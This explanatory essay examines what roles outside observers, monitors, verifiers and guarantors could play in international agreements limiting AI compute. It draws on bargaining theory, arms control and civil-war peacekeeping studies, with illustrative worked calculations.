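# Outside observers, verifiers and guarantors in international agreements on AI compute

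## What a compute agreement would promise and who could check it

In a compute agreement, states agree to limit or declare the AI chips they hold or how they use them. "Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, most of which comes from specialised AI chips in data centres. The case for such agreements starts from risks that cross borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, names two of these risks, that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain and that it could slip out of human control. A state that holds back alone weakens its own AI industry and does little to reduce either risk, because a rival's systems can do the same damage.

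Each side will want to know whether the other is keeping its word before accepting limits itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that states are more likely to agree to rules they can reliably check. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation without checks to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides that would both gain from cooperating fail to do so. But Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a state that expects a decisive and lasting lead in AI has little reason to let anyone monitor it, however good the instruments are.

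The rivals can do the checking themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their bilateral nuclear treaties. They can also bring in an outsider, which may be another state, an international body or a private organisation. The outsider may only watch and report, or it may rule on whether a state complied, or promise to act if a state cheats. Promising to act is a heavy commitment, so it matters a great deal whether an outsider who guarantees nothing still makes the rivals' promise of restraint more credible.

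No binding international limit on compute appears to be in force as of December 2026. The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen in November is about keeping humans involved in military decisions, according to the American account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it does so through its own export controls, not under an agreement between states.

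### Why compute

Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy and share them. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count and that can be in only one place at a time.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, lists four properties that make compute useful for governing AI. Large-scale training is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can withhold them from a particular user, which is much harder to do with an algorithm. Computing power is easy to measure. And only a few firms control key steps of the supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier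 AI* (2025) estimates that one of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The brief, which does not represent the UN's own position, adds that developers cannot do without compute, and that the amount used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

Baker and colleagues reject counting electricity because it has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean prying into much more than AI. Stored data and algorithms would be hard to count because they take up so little space that an inspector could easily miss them.

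Governments worry about what a model can do, and the amount of computation behind it is a stand-in for that. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart acknowledge this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They write that states might ideally allow dangerous AI work only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. They think the field understands AI safety too poorly for that at present, so they use a threshold on training compute instead.

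Compute also becomes a less reliable stand-in for capability over time. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a training run under the limit can eventually produce what the limit was meant to prevent. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation when they are used, without further training. Developers may also split one run across several data centres, or rent chips in a country outside the agreement. For reasons like these, Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed compute limit can hold indefinitely. They see the purpose of verification as monitoring the most advanced systems, so that defences are ready before the same capabilities spread.

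Daley still defends compute as a near-term target, arguing that a large training run is a visible industrial event and can leave evidence before the model is finished. This is a good argument for an agreement meant to give early warning, but a weaker one for an agreement meant to cap what AI can do, because the gap between computation and capability would matter from the start.

### What states could promise

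Negotiators have to turn the goal of "safe AI" into a concrete claim that somebody can check, because an inspector cannot look for "safe AI" in a data centre. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines this step in its own right. Four kinds of claim come up most often.

Each state could keep a register of the AI chips on its territory and declare where they are. Inspectors might then visit data centres to count the chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart paper likens this arrangement to the START nuclear treaties. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone.) Each side would learn from the declarations how much the other could do, though declaring chips would not restrict their use.

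They could also declare large training runs. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. In Daley's example, the United States and China each agree to announce any run above a set number of FLOP in advance and to let it be monitored. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips checks this notice before granting access.

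A FLOP limit goes further, because it forbids runs above the threshold altogether. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap of this kind in 2023. To see what such a limit involves, take round numbers: a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

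and they reach the limit after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A developer with ten times as many chips gets there in under three days, if the run scales perfectly. A checker who reads the logs once a month would learn of the breach when the model already existed.

The remaining promise is to test a model before releasing it widely. In Baker and colleagues' example, a state must measure how much a new model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction and address any unmanageable risk before large-scale release. This rule does not cap computation, but checking it still requires knowledge of the chips, because a checker has to establish that the data centre is running the same model that passed the test, and that the developer did not substitute a weaker one for testing. Testing is itself difficult, and MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were outpacing evaluators' ability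 to test them.

All four promises normally exempt small users. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, so universities and home computers would not be inspected. They concede that this leaves a gap, since an advanced model may be dangerous even without wide deployment.

### Declared and undeclared use

A state can break any of these promises with chips that everyone knows about, or with chips or chip time that it never reported. Baker and colleagues build their whole framework on this distinction between declared and undeclared use. Declared use is the large-scale computing that the inspected state (the one whose compliance is in question) has reported, and undeclared use is any that it has left out.

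For declared use, a checker has to find out whether the report is true and whether the agreement allows the activity it describes. A state might honestly report training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. For undeclared use, the checker has to rule out extra work at known data centres, as well as hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

That makes four routes to a violation, and a cheater will choose the one where the risk of getting caught is lowest. Write *p*₁ to *p*₄ for the chance of catching a large violation on each route while there is still time to respond. The detection probability of the whole system is then roughly

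*p* ≈ min(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄).

Suppose checkers would catch 95% of violations on three of the routes but only 30% of those in hidden data centres. The detection rate for the whole system is then about 30%, and better cameras in the known data centres would not raise it. The formula does not account for a state that spreads its cheating thinly over several routes. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, for instance by setting each route's threshold at half the overall one.

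An outsider who may enter only declared sites can do little about hidden ones, so rivals must rely largely on their own satellites and intelligence services to find them. Harack and colleagues consider these national methods crucial for keeping declarations complete, but doubt that they can reliably reveal what a rival's chips are computing.

Somebody needs access to check whether a state has kept its promise, but access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. This is the transparency-security trade-off. If the inspected state narrows the access, it protects its secrets but leaves the other side less sure that it complied.

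### Four roles

Two questions are enough to tell the possible jobs apart: what may the party see, and what must it do?

| Role | What may it see? | What must it do? | Example from outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Public information and whatever the parties choose to show it | Watch and report, with no duty to judge compliance or to act on a breach | Foreign observers at an election |
| Monitor | Agreed data, continuously, under agreed rights of access | Collect the data and pass it on | The worldwide network of stations that listens for nuclear test explosions |
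| Verifier | Enough evidence to reach a judgement | Judge whether the state kept the rule | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' nuclear declarations |
| Guarantor | Possibly nothing beyond the verifier's finding | Impose a cost, give compensation or give protection after a breach | Britain, one of the powers that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839 |

These are working definitions, and other writers use the terms more loosely. Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance, including what others call reporting or monitoring. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines it as one party's ability "to attest to the actions of another party". Baker and colleagues use the word for detecting violations and treat punishment as a later step. A call for "international verification of AI" can therefore mean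 anything from shared power readings to a formal verdict.

In a compute agreement, an observer could follow the construction of data centres on commercial satellite images without asking anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* similarly separates methods that need little or no access from those that require the suspected state's approval or special rules about hardware. A monitor depends on such approval. Daley notes that, to tell whether a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training workload, from which it could also work out how fast the state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. A guarantor may need neither this information nor access to data centres. For example, a country that supplies chipmaking equipment could promise to stop deliveries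 to whichever side a verifier finds in breach.

The verifier need not be an outsider, since a rival state can judge the evidence itself. One body can also have more than one role. The IAEA gathers data and judges compliance, but it is not a guarantor, because it refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Daley imagines a technical secretariat, jointly controlled by the United States and China, that would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for closer access when something looked wrong. This secretariat would be a monitor that also did part of a verifier's job, but it would not be an outside party, because the rivals would run it.

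It is unclear whether rivals could agree on an outsider. Baker and colleagues study methods of checking and deliberately leave aside which organisations should carry them out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds checks inside the hardware especially attractive where a third party that everyone trusts is hard to find. Such hardware would reduce how much an outsider has to see, but it would not settle who decides what an ambiguous reading means. Daley regards that as a political choice that no cryptographic protocol can make.

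## When an observer is enough and when a guarantor is needed

An agreement on training runs can break down in two ways. In the information problem, each government would keep its word if it could see the other doing the same, but it can't, so it cheats as a precaution or never signs. In the commitment problem, a government comes out ahead by cheating even if its rival catches it. An observer can solve the information problem by supplying information, without promising anything. Solving the commitment problem takes someone who can make cheating less worthwhile, normally a guarantor.

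Proposals for AI agreements tend to treat both the temptation to cheat and mutual distrust as problems to be solved by verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that because some governments may see a strategic benefit in a violation, the others should verify compliance rather than rely on goodwill. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training, makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Verification is necessary, since nobody can respond to a breach that nobody has noticed, but it may not be sufficient. A government that expects a large enough benefit may violate the agreement even if it knows the others will find out.

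### Why bargains fail

The distinction goes back to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper that asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One reason is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that others don't, and have an incentive to misstate them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about how good its army was, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. A state that claims to have shut down its largest training cluster would be in a similar position, since its rival won't take its word and proof may expose its secrets.

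The commitment problem remains even when nobody has any secrets. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Although they understand each other perfectly, they may be unable to leave each other alone without an effective sheriff, because neither can credibly promise to pass up a clear shot. Knowing they will meet again doesn't help, because tit-for-tat works only if the victim survives to retaliate.

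For two states, Fearon turns this into a condition. Let *p*f be state A's chance of winning a war if it attacks first and *p*s its chance if it strikes second, and let *c*A and *c*B be the two sides' costs of fighting, measured as a share of what they are fighting over. No peaceful settlement can hold up by itself if

*p*f − *p*s > *c*A + *c*B.

Suppose attacking first raises side A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7, and a war costs each side 0.15. The advantage of surprise is then 0.4, which exceeds the total cost of 0.3, so any settlement leaves at least one side better off attacking first. An observer who reports an attack only afterwards does not change this, but one who warns that an attack is being prepared removes part of the advantage of surprise. The timing of an observer's reports will matter just as much in agreements on compute.

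Fearon applies similar reasoning to shifts in power. A state that is about to grow stronger can promise to stay reasonable, but both sides know it will want better terms then. Unless a third party can guarantee the deal, the declining state may prefer to fight now than accept worse terms later. Powell (2006) traces both kinds of conflict, and bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, to the same basic mechanism. Compute fits that last description fairly well, since states would use the same chips they are bargaining over to get ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

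Fearon is more cautious about the extreme case, and thinks the advantage of striking first usually shrinks the range of workable settlements but rarely eliminates it. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about that advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He also mentions a remedy that needs no guarantor, in which the rising state gives away or limits some of the sources of its new strength. Under a compute agreement, the state could do this by dismantling chips or moving them out of its control, but not by promising to leave them idle.

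### Why states ask somebody else to look

A treaty body inspects nuclear facilities, while human rights treaties leave most of the monitoring to victims and campaigning groups. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) attributes the difference to whether governments want to protect the victims of a violation and whether those victims can easily detect it. Trade agreements can do without a large inspectorate because exporters notice new import barriers immediately and complain to their governments. In arms control, the victims are other states, which want to protect themselves but feel no effect until somebody tests a weapon. South Africa, for example, largely kept twenty years of nuclear activity out of public view. In such cases, states have to monitor each other, using means such as spies and satellites, or pay a treaty body to do it. The treaty body becomes the more efficient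 choice as the number of parties grows.

Dai warns against copying nuclear inspections into regimes with different incentives. But the comparison with compute is sound on these two tests, because a rival has strong reason to care about an illicit training run and feels no effect from it until the model exists. The argument also implies that two states could rely on monitoring each other, and that the case for a common body gets stronger with each additional country that hosts many chips.

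An outside body's independence matters as well as its cost. *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identifies centralisation and independence as the key properties of such organisations. Centralisation means that one body does a job for all its members, and independence means that it has some freedom to act without their direction. Independence is probably worth more to two hostile governments, because each can build its own monitoring service but can't make that service's findings look disinterested.

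None of this gives the treaty body power to punish. Dai points out that the party that can collect the information is often not the one that can use it to change a state's behaviour. This is a reason to assess separately what detection and punishment contribute.

### The deterrence condition

Take a government that is considering a large undeclared training run, and count its payoff from keeping the agreement as zero. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains *G*. If somebody catches it in time, it forfeits that gain and suffers a loss *L*. With a detection probability *p*, its expected payoff from cheating is

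(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

which is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the detection rate needed to deter a violation. It rises with the temptation and falls with the penalty. The illustrative numbers in the table assume that the rivals alone can detect 30% of violations, that an observer raises this to 70%, and that a guarantor adds 15 to the loss of 5 that the rivals would inflict anyway.

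| Who is involved | *G* | *L* | *p* | Bar | Does detection clear the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals alone | 10 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.67 | No |
| Observer | 10 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Guarantor | 10 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | No, narrowly |
| Observer | 40 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.89 | No |
| Guarantor | 40 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | No |
| Both | 40 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Yes |

When the temptation to cheat is modest, an observer alone is enough to deter it. A guarantor alone falls just short, even though the penalty is four times as large, because a cheater escapes it seven times out of ten. When the temptation is four times as large, deterrence requires both an observer and a guarantor.

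All this assumes that the government believes the guarantor. Suppose it thinks there is only a probability *q* that the guarantor will act. The expected loss is then 5 + 15*q*, and with *G* = 40 and *p* = 0.7 the condition becomes

0.7 > 40 / (45 + 15*q*), or *q* > 0.81.

So a potential violator has to believe there is a roughly 81% chance that the guarantor will carry out its threat. That is hard for an outsider to achieve, because it would have to confront a major power over an agreement between other parties. The guarantor has its own commitment problem, since punishing will harm its interests and the breach will already have happened.

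Better detection could also counter the larger temptation if it exceeds the threshold of 0.89. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) claims that inspectors working alongside laboratory and data-centre staff could make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide. That may be true where the inspectors work, but a cheater would go elsewhere and use the least-watched route.

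If false alarms give an honest state a probability *f* of being wrongly accused and punished, its payoff from compliance falls from zero to −*fL*, and the bar rises to (*G* + *fL*) / (*G* + *L*). With *f* = 0.05, the bars of 0.67 in the table become 0.68, which an observer at 0.7 still narrowly clears. The effect on the honest state is larger, with an expected loss from false accusations of 0.25 when *L* is 5 and 1 when *L* is 20. A harsh guarantee therefore makes the agreement less attractive to a state that never intended to cheat.

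### What a clean report is worth

Deterrence is aimed at a government that might cheat. The other government still has to decide whether to keep restraining itself, which depends on how confident it is that its rival is doing the same.

Suppose it starts out 80% sure that its rival is complying. An observer raises the alarm in 70% of cases where the rival is cheating and, by mistake, in 5% of cases where it is not. The observer now reports that it found nothing. A compliant rival produces a clean report 95% of the time and a cheating one 30% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability of compliance is

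(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.76 / 0.82 ≈ 0.93.

Whether a rise in confidence from 0.80 to 0.93 matters depends on the stakes. Suppose this government would lose nine times as much by holding back alone as it would gain if both sides held back. Restraint is then worthwhile only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival is holding back too. At 0.80 it would give up on the agreement, but a clean report from the observer raises its confidence to 0.93, so it stays in. The observer has solved the simplest form of the information problem without any threat.

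A guarantor could have achieved the same result by promising protection or compensation instead of penalties. If the promise cut the victim's loss from nine times the gain to three times, the required confidence would fall to 75%, and the government's original level of confidence would be enough for it to stay in.

Now let the observer, or whoever controls its reports, suppress half of all alarms. Clean reports come in 97.5% of the cases where the rival complies and 65% of those where it cheats. A clean report now raises belief to only

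(0.8 × 0.975) / (0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.65) = 0.78 / 0.91 ≈ 0.86,

which is no longer enough. The damage to deterrence is worse. The chance that a violation comes to light has dropped from 70% to 35%, little better than what the rivals had without the observer. Once the other government suspects this, its starting belief of 80% will not last long either.

An honest observer can give false reassurance too. If a cheater would run the illicit work at a hidden site that the observer cannot visit, clean reports from the declared sites are equally likely whether or not the rival cheats. Belief that the rival is complying should therefore stay at 80% even after a hundred clean reports, although that many would probably impress legislators.

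Reassurance can also make the rivals careless. In the table the observer lifts detection from 0.3 to 0.7. If its work is independent of the rivals' own intelligence, it must be catching about 57% of violations itself, because

1 − (1 − 0.30)(1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.70.

An observer is useful alongside the rivals' own monitoring, but it can do harm if a government trusts it enough to cut back its own intelligence effort. The cutback would lower the total towards 0.57, below the bar of 0.67.

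### What an observer adds without promising anything

In an agreement without a guarantor, the rivals largely impose the loss of 5 in the table. The United States and the Soviet Union complied with some of their arms control agreements partly because each expected the other to respond to any dramatic breach. The treaties contained no formal enforcement provisions, according to research that Dai cites. An observer makes such retaliation more likely by telling the injured side when to retaliate. It also makes retaliation less likely to hit an innocent state, which matters when the response to suspected cheating is to restart one's own large training runs.

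An outsider can also settle facts that the rivals would otherwise dispute. A rival's accusation carries little weight, because a government that wants to leave an agreement has a strong incentive to accuse the other side of breaking it. Medieval merchants had a similar problem, because nobody outside a dishonest deal could easily tell what had happened. According to Dai, the law merchant, a system of private judges, kept information on who had cheated and passed it on to other traders.

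An observer can report facts, but it cannot settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963, as Daley's article in War on the Rocks recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from them. Both were political judgements, so an observer who reported seismograph readings could not have told the two governments whether five inspections were enough. The treaty of that year left out underground tests.

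A credible public report may also make cheating more damaging to the state that does it. Allies who would dismiss an American or Chinese accusation might react to one from a body they regard as independent, and so might voters and parliaments at home. Dai notes that even suspicion of a violation can harm a state. If publicity doubled *L* from 5 to 10, the bar for the modest temptation would fall from 0.67 to 0.50. For the large temptation it would fall only to 0.80, still too high for an observer at 0.7. Publicity also has less effect on a government that controls its own press and depends little on allies.

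The remaining benefit arises before the observer reports anything. By agreeing to admit inspectors, a state gives its rival evidence that it intends to comply, provided that a would-be cheater would be more reluctant to let them in. Fearon makes the general point that a signal is informative only if a state of the other type might not wish to send it. Suppose the rival initially puts the probability that the state means to comply at 0.80, and that 90% of states that mean to comply would accept inspectors but only 40% of would-be cheaters would. Acceptance then raises the rival's estimate to 0.90, and refusal lowers it to 0.40.

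The transparency-security trade-off, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed for arms control generally, weakens this signal because it gives honest states a reason to refuse access too. If only half of honest states would accept, acceptance raises the belief that a state is honest to just 0.83. The signal works best when access does little harm to a state with nothing to hide and much more to one that is cheating, and designers have some control over that difference.

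### Whether the observer has to be neutral

Most people would want a neutral observer. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, shows why neutrality can destroy a mediator's credibility. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had General Galtieri told that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. It was true, and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where Russian officials say they told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milošević gave in. Kydd's explanation is that Haig sympathised with Britain and would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, whereas Russia was on Serbia's side and had no reason to frighten it without cause. (Other scholars dispute that the invasion threat decided the matter.)

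In Kydd's model, a mediator who favours nobody would not necessarily do better than Haig. A government must decide how much to concede to an opponent who may or may not be willing to fight, and a mediator has some extra information, which is right 60% of the time in Kydd's numerical example. Suppose the mediator learns that the opponent is probably unwilling to fight. If the mediator says so, the government offers less, and the risk of war is 20% by Kydd's formulas. If the mediator lies and says the opponent is probably ready to fight, the government offers more and the risk falls to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always lie in this case, and because the government knows this, it ignores what the mediator says.

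To be believed, the mediator has to care about the government's share as well. In the same example, its bias must be between about 0.78 and 1.38, where 0 means indifference and 1 means caring about the outcome as much as the government does. A less biased mediator would exaggerate the danger to keep the peace, and a more biased one would play it down to prevent a concession. Kydd also cites research by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. This is weak support, because outsiders do not choose conflicts at random and an intervention usually involves much more than advice.

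Kydd's result covers only mediators who advise on an opponent's resolve, whereas an observer of a compute agreement reports on whether a state kept a rule. But an observer who wants above all to preserve the agreement has a similar reason to withhold an alarm, and the calculations on suppressed alarms show the harm this does.

*When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) studies a task closer to the observer's, in which a third party has to convince two mistrustful sides that each will cooperate. If the third party has no built-in commitment to honesty and deals with them only once, it is credible only if it cares about the issue, has moderate preferences and does not find conflict too costly. As in the earlier paper, a third party that wants only cooperation is not credible, but here neither is one that favours either side. The two papers are compatible because the tasks differ. An ally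 can persuade one government to back down, but reassuring both at once takes a third party that does not lean far towards either. This suggests choosing an outsider for a compute agreement that has a real stake in AI risks, rather than one whose main interest is a successful treaty.

Concern for reputation widens the choice of third parties. Kydd finds that wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference, which favours bodies that expect to do the same work for decades. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that deception does more harm to democracies that engage in it, because their media are more likely to expose it.

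Evidence that the rivals can check for themselves may help more than any of this. Kydd's 2003 result applies to cheap talk, the game theory term for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making, and the government in his model cannot check what the mediator tells it. An observer's motives matter much less if it hands over chip counts and instrument readings that both rivals can test, but they matter again wherever secrecy forces it to report only a conclusion.

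### When detection comes too late

The deterrence condition assumes that a cheater who is discovered loses the whole gain. This is optimistic for AI, because a state that has finished training a powerful model will still have the model after inspectors report the violation, along with whatever its researchers learned while training it.

Let *k* be the share of the gain that a cheater keeps after detection. The condition becomes

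*p* > *G* / ((1 − *k*)*G* + *L*).

In the earlier example of a large temptation, with *G* = 40 and *L* = 20, an observer and a guarantor together were just enough to deter cheating. If the cheater keeps half the gain after being caught, the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 0.67 to 40 / (20 + 20) = 1, so the state would lose nothing by cheating even if detection were certain. If it keeps the whole gain, the required probability is 2, which is impossible. This is the pure commitment problem, in which a better observer makes no difference unless it is also faster. With half the gain kept and *p* = 0.7, deterrence would require a total loss of more than about 37, and the guarantor's share of it would have to rise from 15 to more than 32.

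Fast detection can therefore partly replace a guarantor. Monthly checks are too slow for this, but continuous monitoring could catch a run early enough that stopping it removes most of the benefit. An observer who sees the run on its first day pushes *k* towards zero, which the threat of later punishment cannot do.

A decisive lead would be harder to deal with. If the first state to build a sufficiently powerful system could defeat or ignore anyone who tried to punish it, including the guarantor, then *L* would shrink as soon as that state succeeded, however large the guarantor had promised to make it. Daley doubts that a confident leader would accept monitoring at all, and concedes that verification cannot create a common interest in restraint where there is none.

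The strength of this objection depends on how sure governments are that such a lead is available. A state that gives it a 10% chance has less reason to try for it than one that is nearly certain, particularly if a failed attempt would leave it with an angry rival and no agreement. Daley thinks mutual warning is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. An agreement signed under that uncertainty could still collapse later if one government became convinced that it was about to win.

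## What outside parties achieved in peace settlements and arms control

No compute agreement has a track record yet, so evidence about outside parties has to come from other agreements between enemies. Most of it comes from civil wars, which have been common enough for researchers to count and compare. Arms control offers far fewer cases, but they are more like compute agreements because the parties are states and the agreements cover something those states would rather keep.

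### Guarantees in civil war settlements

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only about 20% of civil wars did. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, traces the gap to disarmament. States that make peace keep their armies, so a state that discovers cheating can usually defend itself about as well as before. The two sides in a civil war have to merge or disband their forces, and after that neither can enforce the agreement or survive an attack. Even if both want peace, they may keep fighting unless an outsider protects them during the transition.

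To test this, Walter compared 41 civil wars. She recorded whether an outside power had promised to protect the parties while they carried out a settlement, and graded each promise by strength. A public pledge by the guarantor's leader counted as weak, at least 500 soldiers on the ground as moderate, and at least 10,000 as strong. She counted a settlement as successful if it lasted at least five years. All six wars with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one.

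That comparison overstates the effect of guarantees, because in 24 of the 41 wars the two sides never held formal talks, and an outsider has little reason to guarantee an agreement that nobody is discussing. Walter therefore repeated the test on the 17 wars with negotiations. The talks succeeded in all six cases with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without. If guarantees made no difference, the probability that all six guaranteed cases would be among the eight successes would be about 1 in 440.

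A bigger worry than luck is that outside powers may choose to back agreements that would have held anyway. This selection bias can make an outsider look more useful than it was. Walter checked for it in the record of the negotiations, reasoning that if guarantees were a formality, the parties would have signed as soon as they had settled their grievances. Often they didn't. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo an amnesty, a share of public jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas, but no outsider backed the offer and it failed. In Zimbabwe the rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers, whose presence Robert Mugabe later called "really vital".

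This is good evidence that the parties wanted guarantees, but weaker evidence that guarantees made the peace last, partly because of how Walter classified her cases. She counted a massive foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace to a country otherwise at war, so whether a case had a guarantee depended partly on its outcome. One of her six successes is the Lebanese agreement of 1976, which Syria backed with 30,000 troops, although by most accounts Lebanon's civil war continued until 1990. Another is the Sudanese agreement of 1972, which relied on the personal word of the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. It passes the five-year test, but the war resumed in 1983, nearly eight years after the emperor's death.

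The Sudanese agreement also fits Walter's observation that weak guarantees tended to accompany settlements that left each side with some strength of its own. Southern Sudan kept a regional government, its own tax revenue and half the posts in the army's southern command. The Lebanese agreement of 1976, by contrast, left the political quarrel unsettled and was backed by a huge force. So few cases are only suggestive, but it makes sense that parties who can still protect themselves need less from a guarantor.

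Walter did not set out to measure what observers achieve, and her cases sometimes combine them with soldiers. In Nicaragua, 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers worked alongside 800 armed Venezuelan paratroopers. Her later book, *Committing to Peace*, extends the data to 1992 and describes "third-party enforcement or verification" as critical, which leaves open how much verification could achieve alone. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether forceful guarantees are necessary. El Salvador gives some reason to doubt that they are. The UN sent observers and police there in the early 1990s, but no combat troops, and the civil war did not resume.

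### Observers compared with armed peacekeepers

A later study, Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), does distinguish between types of mission. It followed 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars until the end of 1999. Outsiders sent peacekeepers to 41 of them. War resumed in 39% of the cases with peacekeepers and 42% of those without, so at first glance peacekeeping made almost no difference.

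Fortna suspected selection bias here too, but in the opposite direction. Hospital patients die more often than people at home because they were ill to begin with, and peacekeepers likewise seemed to get the harder cases. She found that missions operating with the parties' consent tended to go to wars without a winner, where both sides could still fight, and seldom to countries with large armies. A signed peace treaty made such a mission less likely.

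She therefore estimated the risk of renewed war while controlling for how the last one ended, how long it lasted, how many people it killed, the country's wealth and several other conditions. She reported the results as hazard ratios, where 1 means that the mission made no difference to the risk at any given moment and 0.5 means that it halved the risk. For the years after the Cold War, the ratio for peacekeepers of any kind was 0.32. If that ratio held throughout, a peace with an even chance of surviving five years without peacekeepers would have about an 80% chance with them.

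| Mission | Cases since 1945 | War resumed | Hazard ratio, whole period | Hazard ratio, after the Cold War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 42% | 1 | 1 |
| Unarmed observers | 8 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Lightly armed troops | 13 | 46% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Troops with a large civilian staff | 7 | 29% | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement troops, who may impose peace | 13 | 46% | 1.88 | 0.57 |

On these figures, unarmed observers reduced the risk of war by about 80%, and enforcement troops did much worse. This is weak evidence that weapons are unnecessary, because only eight cases had an observer mission as their most extensive form of peacekeeping, seven of them after the Cold War. One of the seven was Angola, where the ceasefire of May 1991 collapsed in October 1992. Walter notes that the UNITA rebels then refused to demobilise until the UN had 12,000 peacekeepers in place. Azerbaijan's ceasefire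 of 1994 held until Fortna's data ended, but full-scale war broke out in 2020.

Comparing types of mission is also difficult because governments will tend to send observers where the parties look willing to cooperate and soldiers where they do not. Every enforcement mission after the Cold War went to a war with at least three factions. Fortna could control for deaths and military outcomes, but not for how much the leaders wanted peace, so her comparison between having any peacekeepers and having none is more reliable than her comparison between types of mission.

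Wars between states are a closer parallel to agreements on compute. Fortna's earlier paper, *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), used the same kind of model to study ceasefires in these wars. Peace tended to last longer when there were demilitarised zones, joint commissions for settling disputes, peacekeepers or explicit outside guarantees. Some of these measures work mainly by supplying information or preventing accidents, so the benefits did not come only from threats.

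Observers are less effective during active fighting. *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) used monthly figures on UN personnel and civilian deaths in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. More troops and police were associated with fewer killings of civilians, but more unarmed observers were not. A 2014 study by the same researchers examined battlefield deaths in African civil wars from 1992 to 2011. More armed troops were associated with fewer deaths, but more police or observers were not.

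Monthly figures reduce selection bias because researchers can compare periods of war with many peacekeepers to periods with few, instead of giving a whole mission one label. Some bias remains because the UN decides when to send reinforcements. The estimates understate what troops achieve if the UN sends more when violence is rising, and overstate it if the UN waits for a lull.

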